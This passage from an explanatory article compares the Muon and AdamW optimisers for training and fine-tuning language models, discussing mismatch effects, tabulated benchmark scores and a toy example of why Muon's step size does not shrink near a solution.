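The choice of task probably matters more. Both groups fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and tested it on GSM8K. Muon scored 4.3 points below Adam when Qu and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics alone, but 1.9 points above it when Zhao and colleagues used the broad collection. Zhao and colleagues did find that matched optimisers reduced forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on the original kind of text. Forgetting may do more harm in narrow fine-tuning, where the new data do little to maintain other skills.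 The two groups also used different versions of Muon and different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

The case against a penalty is weaker for models with longer initial training. Zhao and colleagues repeated the four pure combinations with 193 billion tokens:

| First optimiser | Tokens | Score after AdamW | Score after Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 24 billion | 15.8 | 17.2 |
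| Muon | 24 billion | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| AdamW | 193 billion | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Muon | 193 billion | 24.7 | 27.6 |

After the shorter training, fine-tuning with Muon gained 1.4 points on one model and 1.8 on the other. After the longer training, it gained nothing on the AdamW model and 2.9 points on the Muon model. A mismatch would produce this pattern, and the effect is larger than the variation between the three fine-tuning runs. The grid of 49 combinations, which is the main evidence for the conclusion, used only the shorter training. However, Muon matched or beat AdamW on most of the larger published models tested, all of which were first trained with AdamW. The two optimisers also performed about equally in reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a model learns from whether its answers are correct.

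A developer can also change the optimiser partway through the initial training while keeping the same data. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, June 2026) proposes starting with Muon and finishing with AdamW. In its experiment with a small language model trained on Shakespeare, Muon at a constant learning rate reduced the loss quickly for about 500 steps, but the loss then levelled off at a fairly high value. Lowering the learning rate over time helped at the end but slowed the start.

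Their explanation is that Muon's steps do not become shorter near a solution. For a single weight with the loss ½w², Muon without momentum always moves by η towards zero. With η = 0.1 and a start at w = 0.75, it reaches 0.05 after 7 steps and then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 indefinitely. Gradient descent at the same learning rate is still at 0.36 after 7 steps, but it falls below 0.05 after 26 and continues towards zero. Momentum does not remove the problem, because Muon equalises the strengths after averaging the gradients. Adam's steps can shrink because successive gradients that point in opposite directions largely cancel in m but not in v.

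The language-model experiments of Shen and colleagues suggest that switching from Muon to AdamW late in training keeps the fast start and improves the final stage. In the continued-training experiments of Zhao and colleagues, however, more Muon steps gave a lower loss even late in training. These experiments used a low learning rate, which limits how far Muon can overshoot. A late switch to AdamW may therefore help mainly when Muon's learning rate is still too high, in which case lowering it could have the same effect.
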